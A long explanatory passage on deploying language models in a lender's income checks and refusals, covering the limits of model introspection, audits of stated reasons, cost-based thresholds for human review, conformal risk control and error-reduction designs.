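Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models can report their own knowledge of grammar, which they should be well placed to do. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its replies should match them better than they match another model's, but the study found no such advantage. The test covered only open models, and later work describes some of them as small, so the largest commercial models might do better.

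The result is consistent with the self-prediction experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models also predicted their own behavior poorly until they were trained specifically to do so. A lender that buys a general model can't assume the model has been trained to predict its own loan decisions.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) looked for simpler explanations of the positive results. They repeated the injection experiment on open models and added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections at above-chance rates, but they often reported these prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate choice, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. The models may therefore have detected only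 that something was unusual. The researchers had no access to the version of Claude that Lindsey tested, so this explanation may not hold for it.

In some tests, a model has to predict a label calculated from its own internal numbers. In one, Llama 3 70B received a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and had to predict how strongly its network still favored the true answer. It chose the right one of three levels 46% of the time. A simple classifier that received only representations of the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time, so the model may have been using the same clues, such as how common the names are.

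*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that an injection has occurred without being able to identify what was injected. If that is right, a lender could still use this internal signal to decide which files to check, but not to give the reason for a refusal.

### Inside information or a good guess

The main dispute is about privileged access, meaning a source of information about oneself that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognize without observing their own behavior. The paper also describes a disputed case in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own temperature setting. Other researchers showed that any reader could infer the setting from the sentence's wording, so the correct report need not have involved introspection.

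A model can guess a lot about itself from descriptions of language models and from its own earlier output. These guesses may be right often enough to be useful, but they describe what a typical model would do. They are least reliable when the model behaves unusually, which is when a lender most needs an accurate report.

Singh and colleagues also require that, for introspection, the network represent its own state as such. A rule that prints a warning whenever some internal number is too high would detect interventions without meeting this condition. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise argues that correct reports alone are weak evidence of introspection, and calls for evidence about the mechanism that produces them. The warning rule would be good enough for a lender if it worked. Privileged access matters more in practice, because without it the reasons the model gives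 are no better than those an outsider could give.

To check whether a model has inside information about its own decisions, the lender can give a second model the same files and decisions and ask it why the first model decided as it did. Staff then test both models' reasons by changing the files. If the second model's reasons are right as often as the first model's, the first model's reasons contain no detectable inside information.

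### When another model makes the score

Judging a model's stated reason for a decision requires knowing what actually influenced it, and researchers can arrange this by training the influence into the model. In a 2025 study that Singh and colleagues describe, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give random weights to the features of a choice, and the models then reported those weights accurately. This is encouraging, though the reports may come from stored knowledge about the training rather than from observation of each decision. A lender normally has no such list of weights to check its language model's stated reasons against.

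It does have one if a conventional model makes the score. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two scoring models, a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, on 39,239 past loans with 24 features each. They calculated how much each feature contributed to each borrower's score, using the coefficients for the logistic regression and SHAP for the XGBoost model. SHAP divides a score among the features according to how much each one changes the prediction.

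In the first test, three language models received a ranked list of features and instructions to copy the names in order. They made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in a feature name. The task was very easy, since the models only had to copy names and wrote no sentences.

In the second test, the models received the borrower's details and the predicted risk, and had to name the four most important features themselves. The table gives the average share of their four choices that matched the calculated top four, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

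| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would identify 17% of the four main factors on average. Without examples, two of the language models did worse than that on the logistic regression, presumably because they kept choosing features that sound important in lending but mattered little to this scoring model. None of the nearly 3,000 answers given without examples named all four factors correctly. A refusal letter based on these answers would have included, on average, fewer than one of the four real main factors.

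### An audit of a written explanation

A model that copies a list correctly may still fail to turn it into correct sentences. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a small language model the four strongest influences on an applicant's credit score and whether each raised or lowered the risk. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The scoring system estimated the probability of default at 94%.

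The explanation was fluent and correctly described the risk as high. It attributed this partly to the applicant's age, income and plans for a venture, although all three had lowered the calculated risk and age was not among the four influences supplied. It omitted the loan amount, by far the strongest influence. Pratama and Tseng suggest that the model's general associations, such as young borrowers being risky, overrode the evidence in the prompt.

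This is a single case, and Pratama and Tseng state that it does not estimate how often such failures occur. The language model, phi-2, has only 2.7 billion parameters and dates from 2023, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. The case does show that a language model can be given the right reasons and still fail to repeat them.

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks that software can run on every explanation. Each factor in the text must be among those supplied, the text must give the right direction for each, and it must mention the strongest one. If an explanation fails, the lender sends a standard text filled in from the calculated factors. All three checks would have stopped this explanation.

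However, they can't correct a poor list of factors. When the researchers compared SHAP with LIME, another common method, the two shared eight of their top ten features but often ranked them differently. Income also pushed the risk one way for 53% of the applicants examined and the other way for the rest.

A list can also be accurate but unhelpful. Earlier defaults had almost no direct effect on this system's scores, because they had already influenced the loan grade, which was a separate input. An applicant who is told only that their grade was poor doesn't learn that earlier defaults contributed to it.

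### When the language model decides

In both credit studies, the language model's task was to explain another model's score. If the language model itself recommends refusing a loan, staff have to measure what influenced it by changing details in the files and checking how the recommendation changes.

Suppose the lender tests a model that recommends decisions from the whole file, and staff collect 100 of its refusals. For each one, they correct the problem given in the model's explanation and run the file again. They also make a separate version in which they correct another weak point that is not in the explanation.

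| What staff change | Refusals that become approvals, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| The problem that the model named | 58 |
| Another weak point | 31 |

Allowing for the 4 decisions that changed by themselves, the named problem was decisive in roughly 54 cases. In roughly 27, an unmentioned weak point was decisive, so the stated reason was at best incomplete. The two groups can overlap, since an applicant just below the approval threshold may pass if either problem is corrected.

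The stated reason was true in some of the 42 refusals that did not change when staff corrected the named problem. An applicant may have both a low income and a very recent job, either of which is enough for a refusal. Staff can find such cases by correcting both problems at once. If neither correction alone changes the decision but the two together do, both were reasons. Staff also have to make each change throughout the file. If they raise the income on the payslips but leave the bank statements as they were, the model may refuse the application because the documents don't match.

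### What a stated reason can document

A stored explanation records what the model wrote about an application and when. It can also point staff to facts they can check. If it cites a monthly income of $2,850, they can compare that figure with the payslip. But a correct figure doesn't show that income led to the refusal. If the explanation doesn't mention the applicant's name or neighborhood, that isn't evidence that the model ignored them.

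A refusal letter has to name the factors that the lender actually considered, so the lender needs a record that doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. If a fixed rule compares the applicant's income with a minimum, the record consists of the rule, the income and the result. The model can then put the reason into plain words, and software can check that the wording matches the record. If an underwriter makes the decision, the underwriter should write down the reasons before seeing the model's explanation, because it is easy to adopt a well-written reason.

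If the model decides alone, the best available record is the changed files and the model's decisions on them. For one applicant, the record might show that the model refused in nine of ten runs with the real income and approved in nine of ten with an income above the minimum. That is good evidence that income mattered for this applicant, with this version of the model and these instructions, but it doesn't rule out other reasons that staff never tested.

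## Setting the point at which the model must hand over

Testing can't make the model right on every file, so the invented lender needs a rule for which files a person must check. The lender can attach a confidence figure to each answer, but it still has to decide how much confidence is enough to skip the check. That depends on the costs of a mistake and of a check.

### A threshold from two costs

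Suppose the model's answer on a file is right with probability p. If the lender uses the answer unchecked, it loses $1,000 with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is $1,000 × (1 − p). A check by a person costs $25 whatever the answer. Assume for now that reviewers catch every error. Using the answer unchecked is then cheaper if

1,000 × (1 − p) < 25, which means p > 1 − 25/1,000 = 97.5%.

In general, the model should answer alone only if p, the probability that its answer is correct, exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. C. K. Chow analyzed this trade-off in 1970 in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. The threshold depends on the costs, not on the model. If a review costs $25 and a wrong answer costs $10,000, the threshold is 99.75%. If a review costs $100 and a wrong answer costs $1,000, it is 90%.

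The rule assumes that a review produces the right answer, so it doesn't apply to files with a missing payslip, which have to go back to the applicant.

### The lender's choice

In the lender's confidence table, the model was right on 388 of the 400 files it marked 99% and on 92 of the 100 it marked 90%.

| Policy for the 500 test files | Wrong answers used | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
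|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | 20 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Automate the 400 files marked 99% | 12 | $12,000 | $2,500 | $14,500 |
| Review everything | 0 | $0 | $12,500 | $12,500 |

Staff who compare the stated confidence with the threshold would automate the 400 files, because 99% is above 97.5%. But the measured accuracy on those files is 97%, below the threshold. An unchecked answer in this group costs $30 on average, $5 more than a review, so automating all 400 files costs $2,000 more, which is the difference between the last two rows. Staff therefore have to compare measured accuracy, rather than stated confidence, with the threshold.

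The test found 12 errors in the 400 files, close to the 10 at which the two policies would be equally expensive. The interval for this group is 1.7% to 5.2%, so the true error rate could be on either side of the break-even rate of 2.5%. If it is 3%, staff would need to test about 4,000 such files to rule out 2.5%. A lender that reviews everything doesn't have to pay for a separate test, because it collects these comparisons in about six months, provided reviewers write down their own answers before they see the model's. A wrong choice in the meantime would also be fairly cheap, since automating the 8,000 such files in a year would waste $40,000 at a true error rate of 3%.

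### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A wrong approval and a wrong refusal rarely cost the same. Let *q* be the probability that the applicant meets the minimum income, and call the cost of a wrong approval *a*, the cost of a wrong refusal *b* and the cost of a review *r*. On average, approving without a review costs (1 − *q*) × *a*, and refusing without one costs *q* × *b*. The cheapest policy is to approve automatically if *q* is above 1 − *r*/*a*, refuse automatically if *q* is below *r*/*b*, and send every application in between to a person.

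Suppose a wrong approval costs the lender $2,000, while a wrong refusal costs it only the $200 it would have earned on the loan. The model may then approve alone when the chance that the applicant qualifies is above 98.75%, and refuse alone when that chance is below 12.5%. In the earlier example, 12 of the model's 100 "no" answers were wrong. At that 12% error rate, just within the limit, the lender would save money by letting the model refuse people on its own, even though about one in eight of them would in fact qualify.

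If the lender also counts a loss of $800 to the applicant, a wrong refusal costs $1,000 and the limit falls to 2.5%. Every refusal then goes to a person unless the lender can identify refusals that are less likely to be wrong.

### Telling the model the penalty

A lender could also state the cost of an error in the instructions and let the model decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for test questions that include the scoring rules for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

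Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p) × L points from answering. This is above zero if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make the model answer only above a threshold t, the tester sets t = L/(1 + L), which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

For the lender's threshold of 97.5%, L is 39. The lender's costs give the same ratio, because compared with a review, a right automatic answer saves $25 and a wrong one costs $975 more. The tester can also create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

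Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Each cell in the table shows the score without this check, followed by the score with it.

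| Model | No rubric, no penalty | No rubric, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

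The first column is plain accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut this share from 44% to 14% of all questions but also lowered accuracy by 7 points. With a stated rubric, the check improved every score. However, the gain in the column with no penalty comes from a different procedure. Abstaining earns nothing there, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

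Kalai and colleagues also tested penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models had negative scores at both, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right, despite the prompt's instruction to answer only when more than 90% confident. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The lender's penalty of 39 is far higher than any in the experiment.

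Prompt wording can also make a model less cautious than a lender needs. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions when the prompt contained no rubric, but only 1.5% when it was told that errors carried no penalty. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Adding an instruction to be helpful might similarly remove the caution that a lender relies on.

The experiment used trivia questions without documents, so the scores don't carry over to loan files. It still gives the lender a good reason to apply the threshold in separate software, whatever penalty the prompt states.

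### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of files that the model answers alone, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold. The lender's two stated confidence figures give only two useful points on the curve, 3% risk at 80% coverage and 4% risk at 100% coverage.

Suppose staff switch to a finer score, such as a token probability, and rank the 500 test files by it.

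| Files automated | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 1 | 0.5% | $8,500 |
| 300 | 60% | 3 | 1% | $8,000 |
| 400 | 80% | 8 | 2% | $10,500 |
| 500 | 100% | 20 | 4% | $20,000 |

Automating 300 files is the cheapest of these options, costing $4,500 less than reviewing everything. The model's accuracy is the same as before, so the whole saving comes from better ranking. Automating another 100 files would save $2,500 in reviews but add $5,000 in mistakes, because those files contain 5 errors. The overall risk across all 400 files would still be 2%, below the limit of 2.5%. Chow's rule applies to the files nearest the threshold, whose risk can exceed the limit even when the average over all the automated files does not.

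*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a model trained to abstain gives only one point on such a graph, while a threshold lets the user choose any point on the curve. In the paper's preliminary experiments, a model trained to abstain with a method called TruthRL made fewer errors at the same coverage than the original model with a threshold. With the best confidence measure, however, the trained model was on average no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and its remaining advantage came from giving better answers. A lender may therefore do best with a stronger model and a threshold set outside the model, which the lender can move when its costs change.

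Before staff look for a threshold, they can calculate whether a target is realistic. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the smallest possible hand-over share. If the model is wrong on a share μ of all files and the lender wants at most a share α of the automatic answers to be wrong, people must take at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the files. With μ at 4% and α at 1%, that is about 3%, or 303 files in 10,000. A lender could reach this minimum only if its confidence scores put every wrong answer below every right one. In the invented ranking above, reaching 1% takes 40% of the files.

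When staff choose a threshold because it looked best on one set of files, it needs testing on new files, as recalibrated confidence figures do. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that safe use requires controlling the error rate among accepted answers, which a curve alone doesn't do.

### Conformal prediction with 19 files

Conformal prediction methods use past cases with known answers to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. The version that best fits the income check is in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024). It collects repeated answers to the same question, uses the model itself to check whether two answers match, and takes the number that agree as the confidence score.

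Suppose the lender wants at most 10% of all files to receive a wrong automatic answer. Staff take 19 files with known answers, called the calibration set, run each one through the model ten times and count how many runs agree with the most common answer. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong answers that the model would give without handing over, add 1, and divide by 20, the number of files plus 1.

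| Runs that agree | Files | Wrong | Wrong answers at or above this level | (Wrong + 1)/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 15% |
| 6 or fewer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% |

They then choose the lowest threshold at which the last column is at most 10%, which is eight agreeing runs. The software runs the model ten times on each new application, answers if at least eight runs agree, and otherwise passes the application to a person.

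This works because each of the 20 files, the 19 old ones and the new one, is equally likely to be the new one if they all come from the same stream of applications. If a threshold lets through at most 2 wrong answers among the 20, the chance that the new file's answer is one of them is therefore at most 2 in 20. Staff don't yet know whether the model's answer on the new file is right, so the formula adds 1 to count it as wrong.

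This argument needs no assumption about how the model works or whether its confidence is calibrated. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless, but the lender then has to hand over most of its files. Errors that all ten runs share also count in the calibration set, so the threshold becomes stricter to make up for them.

The added 1 makes strict targets impossible to meet with few files. For a target of 1%, staff need at least 99 calibration files, even if the model gets all of them right. With the lender's 500 files, the threshold can let through at most 4 wrong answers, since (4 + 1)/501 is just under 1%. The lender chooses the target as a matter of policy, and the resulting threshold may differ from the one that minimizes cost, so staff should calculate the cost of both.

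### Taking doubtful claims out of a memo

A credit memo contains many statements, and handing the whole memo to a person because one is doubtful would waste most of it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead use software that splits a text into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold.

To set the threshold, staff check every claim in n sample texts. For each text, they find the lowest threshold at and above which all the remaining claims are right. They sort these n values from smallest to largest and, for a target error rate α, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 texts and a target of 10%, that is the 18th smallest. On average, at least 90% of new texts will then contain no false claim.

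Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets and scored each claim by how often it appeared in five other answers to the same question. For short biographies, the share of texts without a false claim rose from about 30% to 80%, and about half of the claims remained. For mathematics problems, the share rose from 75% to as much as 95%. GPT-4 is now old, but the method doesn't depend on the model.

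A loan memo with only true claims can still mislead. If the software deletes an uncertain sentence about missed payments and keeps a certain one about a high salary, the memo meets the guarantee but gives the loan officer the wrong impression. Marking doubtful claims for checking would be safer than deleting them. Deletion also causes problems in a calculation, because later steps rely on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning.

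### What the guarantee limits

The 10% in the income example is a share of all files, including those that people handle. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues don't count an abstention as an error, so a model can meet a low limit even if many of its automatic answers are wrong. If the model answers 20% of the files without a person and 1% of all files receive a wrong automatic answer, 5% of the automatic answers are wrong. Chow's rule would reject those answers as a group, because 5% is twice the lender's limit.

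Newer methods directly control the error rate among the automatic answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) looks for a threshold at which the expected number of wrong automatic answers is no more than α times the expected number of automatic answers. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate as the calibration set grows. The paper also describes an earlier method, COIN, that uses upper confidence bounds to limit the same rate with high probability. Other methods produce a set of candidate answers that is likely to include an acceptable one, which would be little use for a yes-or-no check. According to *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), these kinds of methods differ in what they control and can't be ranked simply from weak to strong. A lender that buys software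 with a "guaranteed 1% error rate" should ask what the 1% is a percentage of.

The basic guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets that staff might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low, and the lender will use it for every application until the next calibration. Mohri and Hashimoto split their data at random 1,000 times and set the threshold on 25 texts each time. The share of fully correct texts averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

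Staff who want to be 95% sure that their chosen threshold meets its target can use a simple bound, which adds √(ln 20/(2n)) to the error rate measured on n files. With 500 files, this adds 5.5 percentage points, so the bound cannot confirm a 1% target even if the model makes no errors on them. Staff would need about 15,000 files before it could. Other bounds are tighter when errors are rare. Kotte compared three bounds across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the simplest bound confirmed a usable threshold in 51 cases and the best in 80. In most of the remaining cases, the models made too many errors for a threshold to be confirmed.

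### When applicants change

All of these guarantees assume that new files resemble the calibration files. If the new payroll company's payslips lead all ten runs to the same mistake, those files pass the threshold, because it was set on calibration files that included nothing like them.

Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each result didn't help with these abrupt changes between datasets, whichever of seven step sizes Kotte used. When the data changed gradually, the same adjustments reduced the share of missed targets from 60% to 4%. The study is a preprint by a single researcher and tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the theory predicts the same weakness for any model.

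Adjusting the threshold also requires finding out quickly whether each automatic answer was right. Most wrong refusals are never discovered, so the lender would have to check a sample of automatic decisions by hand. A simpler precaution is to hand staff every file of a kind they have not tested the model on, however confident the model is. Dixon similarly recommends that software use a model's probability only within the range of cases where tests have validated it, and otherwise abstain, ask for a review or seek more evidence.

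### Errors concentrated in one group

A guarantee on the average error rate can hold even when most of the errors fall in one group. Suppose the lender meets its 1% target, with wrong automatic answers on 100 of 10,000 files. If 60 of those 100 files belong to the 500 applicants with irregular pay, 12% of that group gets a wrong automatic answer, compared with 0.4% of everyone else.

The lender can calibrate a separate threshold for applicants with irregular pay, which gives them their own guarantee, if it has enough of their files. A random sample of 500 contains about 25, and with that many the lowest target the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. The 200 irregular-pay files from the lender's stratified test would allow a 1% target, with at most one wrong answer above the threshold. Staff can't do this for every small group, so some applicants will always depend on a guarantee calculated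 mostly from other people's files.

### Who waits for a person

Stricter protection for applicants with irregular pay means that more of them wait. If the lender allows errors in at most 1% of automatic answers within each group, then by Kotte's formula the model must hand over at least 22% of applicants with irregular pay, where the measured error rate is 23%, and at least 2% of those with ordinary pay, where it is 3%. An applicant with a monthly salary would usually get an answer in minutes, while a seasonal worker would often have to wait for a reviewer.

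For most people in that position, a delay is better than an unchecked answer. An unchecked answer on an irregular file has an expected error cost of $230, so the lender could spend $100 on a same-day review and still do much better than by automating the decision. The unfairness arises mainly if the lender keeps the savings from ordinary files and lets the reviewed ones wait in a queue. Some applicants will then give up and borrow elsewhere, and the lender will record them as withdrawn.

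Chow's rule can include the cost of delay. If waiting costs the applicant $50, the total cost of a review rises to $75 and the threshold falls from 97.5% to 92.5%, so fewer applicants wait but more get a wrong answer. The lender should therefore count the cost of delay only if it also counts what a wrong answer costs the applicant.

If staff record the hand-over share and the waiting time for each type of employment, they can see whether the burden is shifting. The lender also needs enough reviewers for the threshold it chooses. Automating 60% of 10,000 files a year still leaves 4,000 for people to check, and a lender that staffs for 2,000 will be under pressure to lower the threshold to clear the queue.

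## Reducing the errors that reach a decision

If the model makes fewer mistakes, the invented lender can hand over fewer files. The lender can apply most remedies itself, by changing the model's task and how it handles the output. Retraining a model to be more cautious is mostly up to its developer, so a lender would usually consider that last.

### Leaving the decision to a rule

The first remedy is to use the language model only to extract facts. It returns each figure with the page it came from, ordinary code checks the figures and does the arithmetic, and a written rule or a tested statistical model makes the decision. This reduces errors and avoids most of the self-knowledge problem with refusal letters.

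Suppose the lender averages pay after tax over three months. One applicant's payslips show $2,850, $3,020 and $3,040, an average of $2,970, so the right answer is "no". The first payslip also shows $3,600 before tax and $750 in deductions. For each payslip, the model has to return the name, month, pay before tax, deductions, pay after tax and page number.

| What the model gets wrong | What the code does | Result |
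|---|---|---|
| Adds a $400 bonus that isn't in the file | Looks for the amount on the cited page | Caught |
| Gives $3,600 as the first month's pay after tax | Subtracts the deductions from the pay before tax | Caught, because the result is $2,850 |
| Returns the second payslip twice and omits the third | Requires three different months | Caught |
| Reads the payslips of a relative with the same name | Compares the names | Missed |
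| Includes overtime, although the policy doesn't specify whether it counts | Has no rule to apply | Missed |

The page reference alone would not catch the wrong $3,600, because that figure does appear on the page. With that error, the average would have been $3,220 and the applicant would have passed the income rule. With the right figures, the code calculates $2,970, the rule gives "no", and the refusal letter can name income as the reason. If the average had been above $3,000, the file would have gone on to the scoring model.

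If 5 of the 20 errors in the lender's test were wrong conclusions from correctly read figures, the fixed rule removes all 5. That prevents about 100 errors a year and saves $100,000. The other checks catch some of the remaining 15. The cost is mainly programming, plus $25 for every file that fails a check and goes to a person, including some files that the model read correctly.

The Erste Bank prototype also separates the steps, though a language model still gives each verdict. Experts can correct the extracted rules before use, and staff can see whether a mistake arose in extracting a rule or in applying it. Leaving verdicts to the model is risky. Voboril reports that the model identified one of the two known exceptions that the prototype missed, but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned the exception. Code that flags every identified exception would not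 have made this mistake.

### A comparison in insurance

The closest controlled comparison is from insurance. In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) wrote 635 artificial applications for small-business policies, 127 in each of five categories. The software had to accept each application, reject it or refer it to a person. One version made a single call to a language model with the underwriting rules in the prompt. Another searched the rulebook for relevant passages. A staged version looked first for clear decisions, then for missing facts, and then checked rules that required several steps. The table shows the share of correct decisions with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

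| Type of application | Single call | With search | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all rules | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Needs several steps | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact available elsewhere | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact unavailable | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The staged version improved most on applications that nobody could decide from the available information. It still accepted or rejected 20 of those 127, compared with 55 for the single call. It took 4.7 seconds per application instead of 1.6, a delay that matters little compared with a wrong decision. The older and much cheaper GPT-4o-mini got 85.1% right in the staged version, more than GPT-5.2 did in a single call.

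These results support dividing up the work, but they don't test the lender's design directly, because language models carried out the staged checks and the applications were invented. Only the staged version looked up outside data, which may explain part of its gain in cases where a missing fact was available elsewhere.

### What a fixed rule leaves

Code that applies a rule correctly can still reach the wrong result if it is given wrong facts. In *Machina Pauliana* (2026), language models read the facts of ten Dutch insolvency cases and a program applied the law on reversing deals that harm creditors. In one case, all three models tested found no proof that the debtor knew of the harm, so the program wrongly concluded that the deal could not be reversed.

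The rule itself can also be wrong if a language model wrote it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models make systematic mistakes on rules with nested exceptions. It proposes having a model write the rules as code, which a fixed engine then applies. The engine agreed completely with the test's formal rules because it was executing them, but this doesn't show that the rules match the original policy. The paper also presents its authors' own product. A lender should have an underwriter compare the coded rules with the policy before using them.

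The case for letting a statistical model judge default risk is weaker if a language model predicts it equally well. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT predicted the outcomes of LendingClub loans about as well as machine-learning models did, and that adding a machine-learning prediction to the prompt improved the results further. But LendingClub's records are public, so GPT's training data may have included them, which could have inflated the results.

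Even if a language model were as accurate as a statistical model, a lender would still have reasons to prefer the statistical model. In *RLIE* (2025), language models wrote rules for a range of prediction tasks. Combining the rules by logistic regression gave steadier results than giving the rules and their weights back to a language model. A statistical model also provides a ranked list of factors for the refusal letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* showed that language models can copy such a list almost perfectly.

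### Retrieval from source documents

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. This can supply facts that the model never learned, such as the lender's current policy, and so reduces one kind of uncertainty. Retrieval can fail in three ways.

- The search returns the wrong passage, such as last year's income rule. Storing a date with every document and excluding expired ones prevents many of these mistakes.
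- The model misreads the right passage, for example by taking the pay before tax from the correct payslip. Arithmetic checks catch some of these errors.
- The model adds something that no passage supports, such as a guarantee from the applicant's parents. The lender can require a quotation for every claim and have code look for it in the source, though a genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim.

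In the insurance comparison, adding a search slightly lowered overall accuracy. The single call already had rulebook text in its prompt, so the test compares ways of supplying the rules. In one example, a 12,000-square-foot shop uses half its space for groceries, and the rule limits the grocery area to 5,000 square feet. The model has to both find that rule and calculate that the grocery area is 6,000 square feet.

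Retrieval can also make a model abstain less often. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on four sets of factual questions. With retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%, and its right answers rose from 22.7% to 38.6%. Llama 3.1 8B's right answers also rose, from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 54.1% because it abstained less often. On the hardest set, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama's right answers rose by 2 percentage points and its wrong answers by 8. Both models date from 2024, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. A lender can repeat the comparison by counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions with and without retrieval.

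Retrieval affects robustness too, because the same passages in a different order can lead to a different answer. Khatchadourian and Franco sorted passages by relevance, then by section and position in the document, so that equally relevant passages always appeared in the same order. They introduced this sorting together with other controls, so its separate effect is unknown, but it takes almost no extra work.

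### Fixed formats and fixed versions

A lender can restrict the model's output to a schema, a list of permitted fields and values. This prevents answers that other software can't read, but the answers can still be false, since "3600" is a valid number whether or not it is the right figure. The schema also needs a value such as "unclear", or it will force the model to guess when a payslip is missing. It should put the evidence before any verdict, as a credit memo does. If the output doesn't fit the schema, the safest response is to refer the application to a person, as Richardson and colleagues did.

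The evidence is mixed on whether formats make answers more repeatable. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) summarise an experiment by Dhage on AI agents doing regulated tasks. Checking only the finished output had inconsistent effects. When software also checked the agent's plan before the agent could use any tools, most configurations became fully reproducible, though some became slower.

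Mandl and colleagues recommend fixing the prompt, the model version, the settings and the conditions for accepting an output before each run. They treat the output as a proposal until it meets those conditions. They developed this approach for software engineering and did not test it in an experiment. It suits loan files, though, because two extracts with different wording are equivalent if all their figures and dates match.

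The conditions have to match the decision. Khatchadourian and Franco treated numbers within 5% of each other as equal, a tolerance they based on accounting practice. An income of $2,900 would then count as equal to $3,000, although the lender's rule gives different results for the two.

Keeping the same model version prevents changes that come with an update, but the model's existing errors remain. The software that runs the model can also still change. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a September 2025 report in which Anthropic traced anomalies in Claude's output to faulty sampling software that affected only some batch sizes. A lender that keeps the same version therefore still needs its monthly reruns. It also goes without improvements until it has tested a newer version.

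### Checking by a second model

A lender can run a second model on each file and send every disagreement to a person, which catches errors that only one model makes. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always agree, so the result depends on how many errors the models share. The table assumes that the second model also gets 20 of the 500 test files wrong, and it leaves out the small cost of running that model.

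| Errors that both models make | Disagreements a person checks | Wrong answers used | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 1 | $1,950 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | $10,500 |
| 15 | 10 | 15 | $15,250 |

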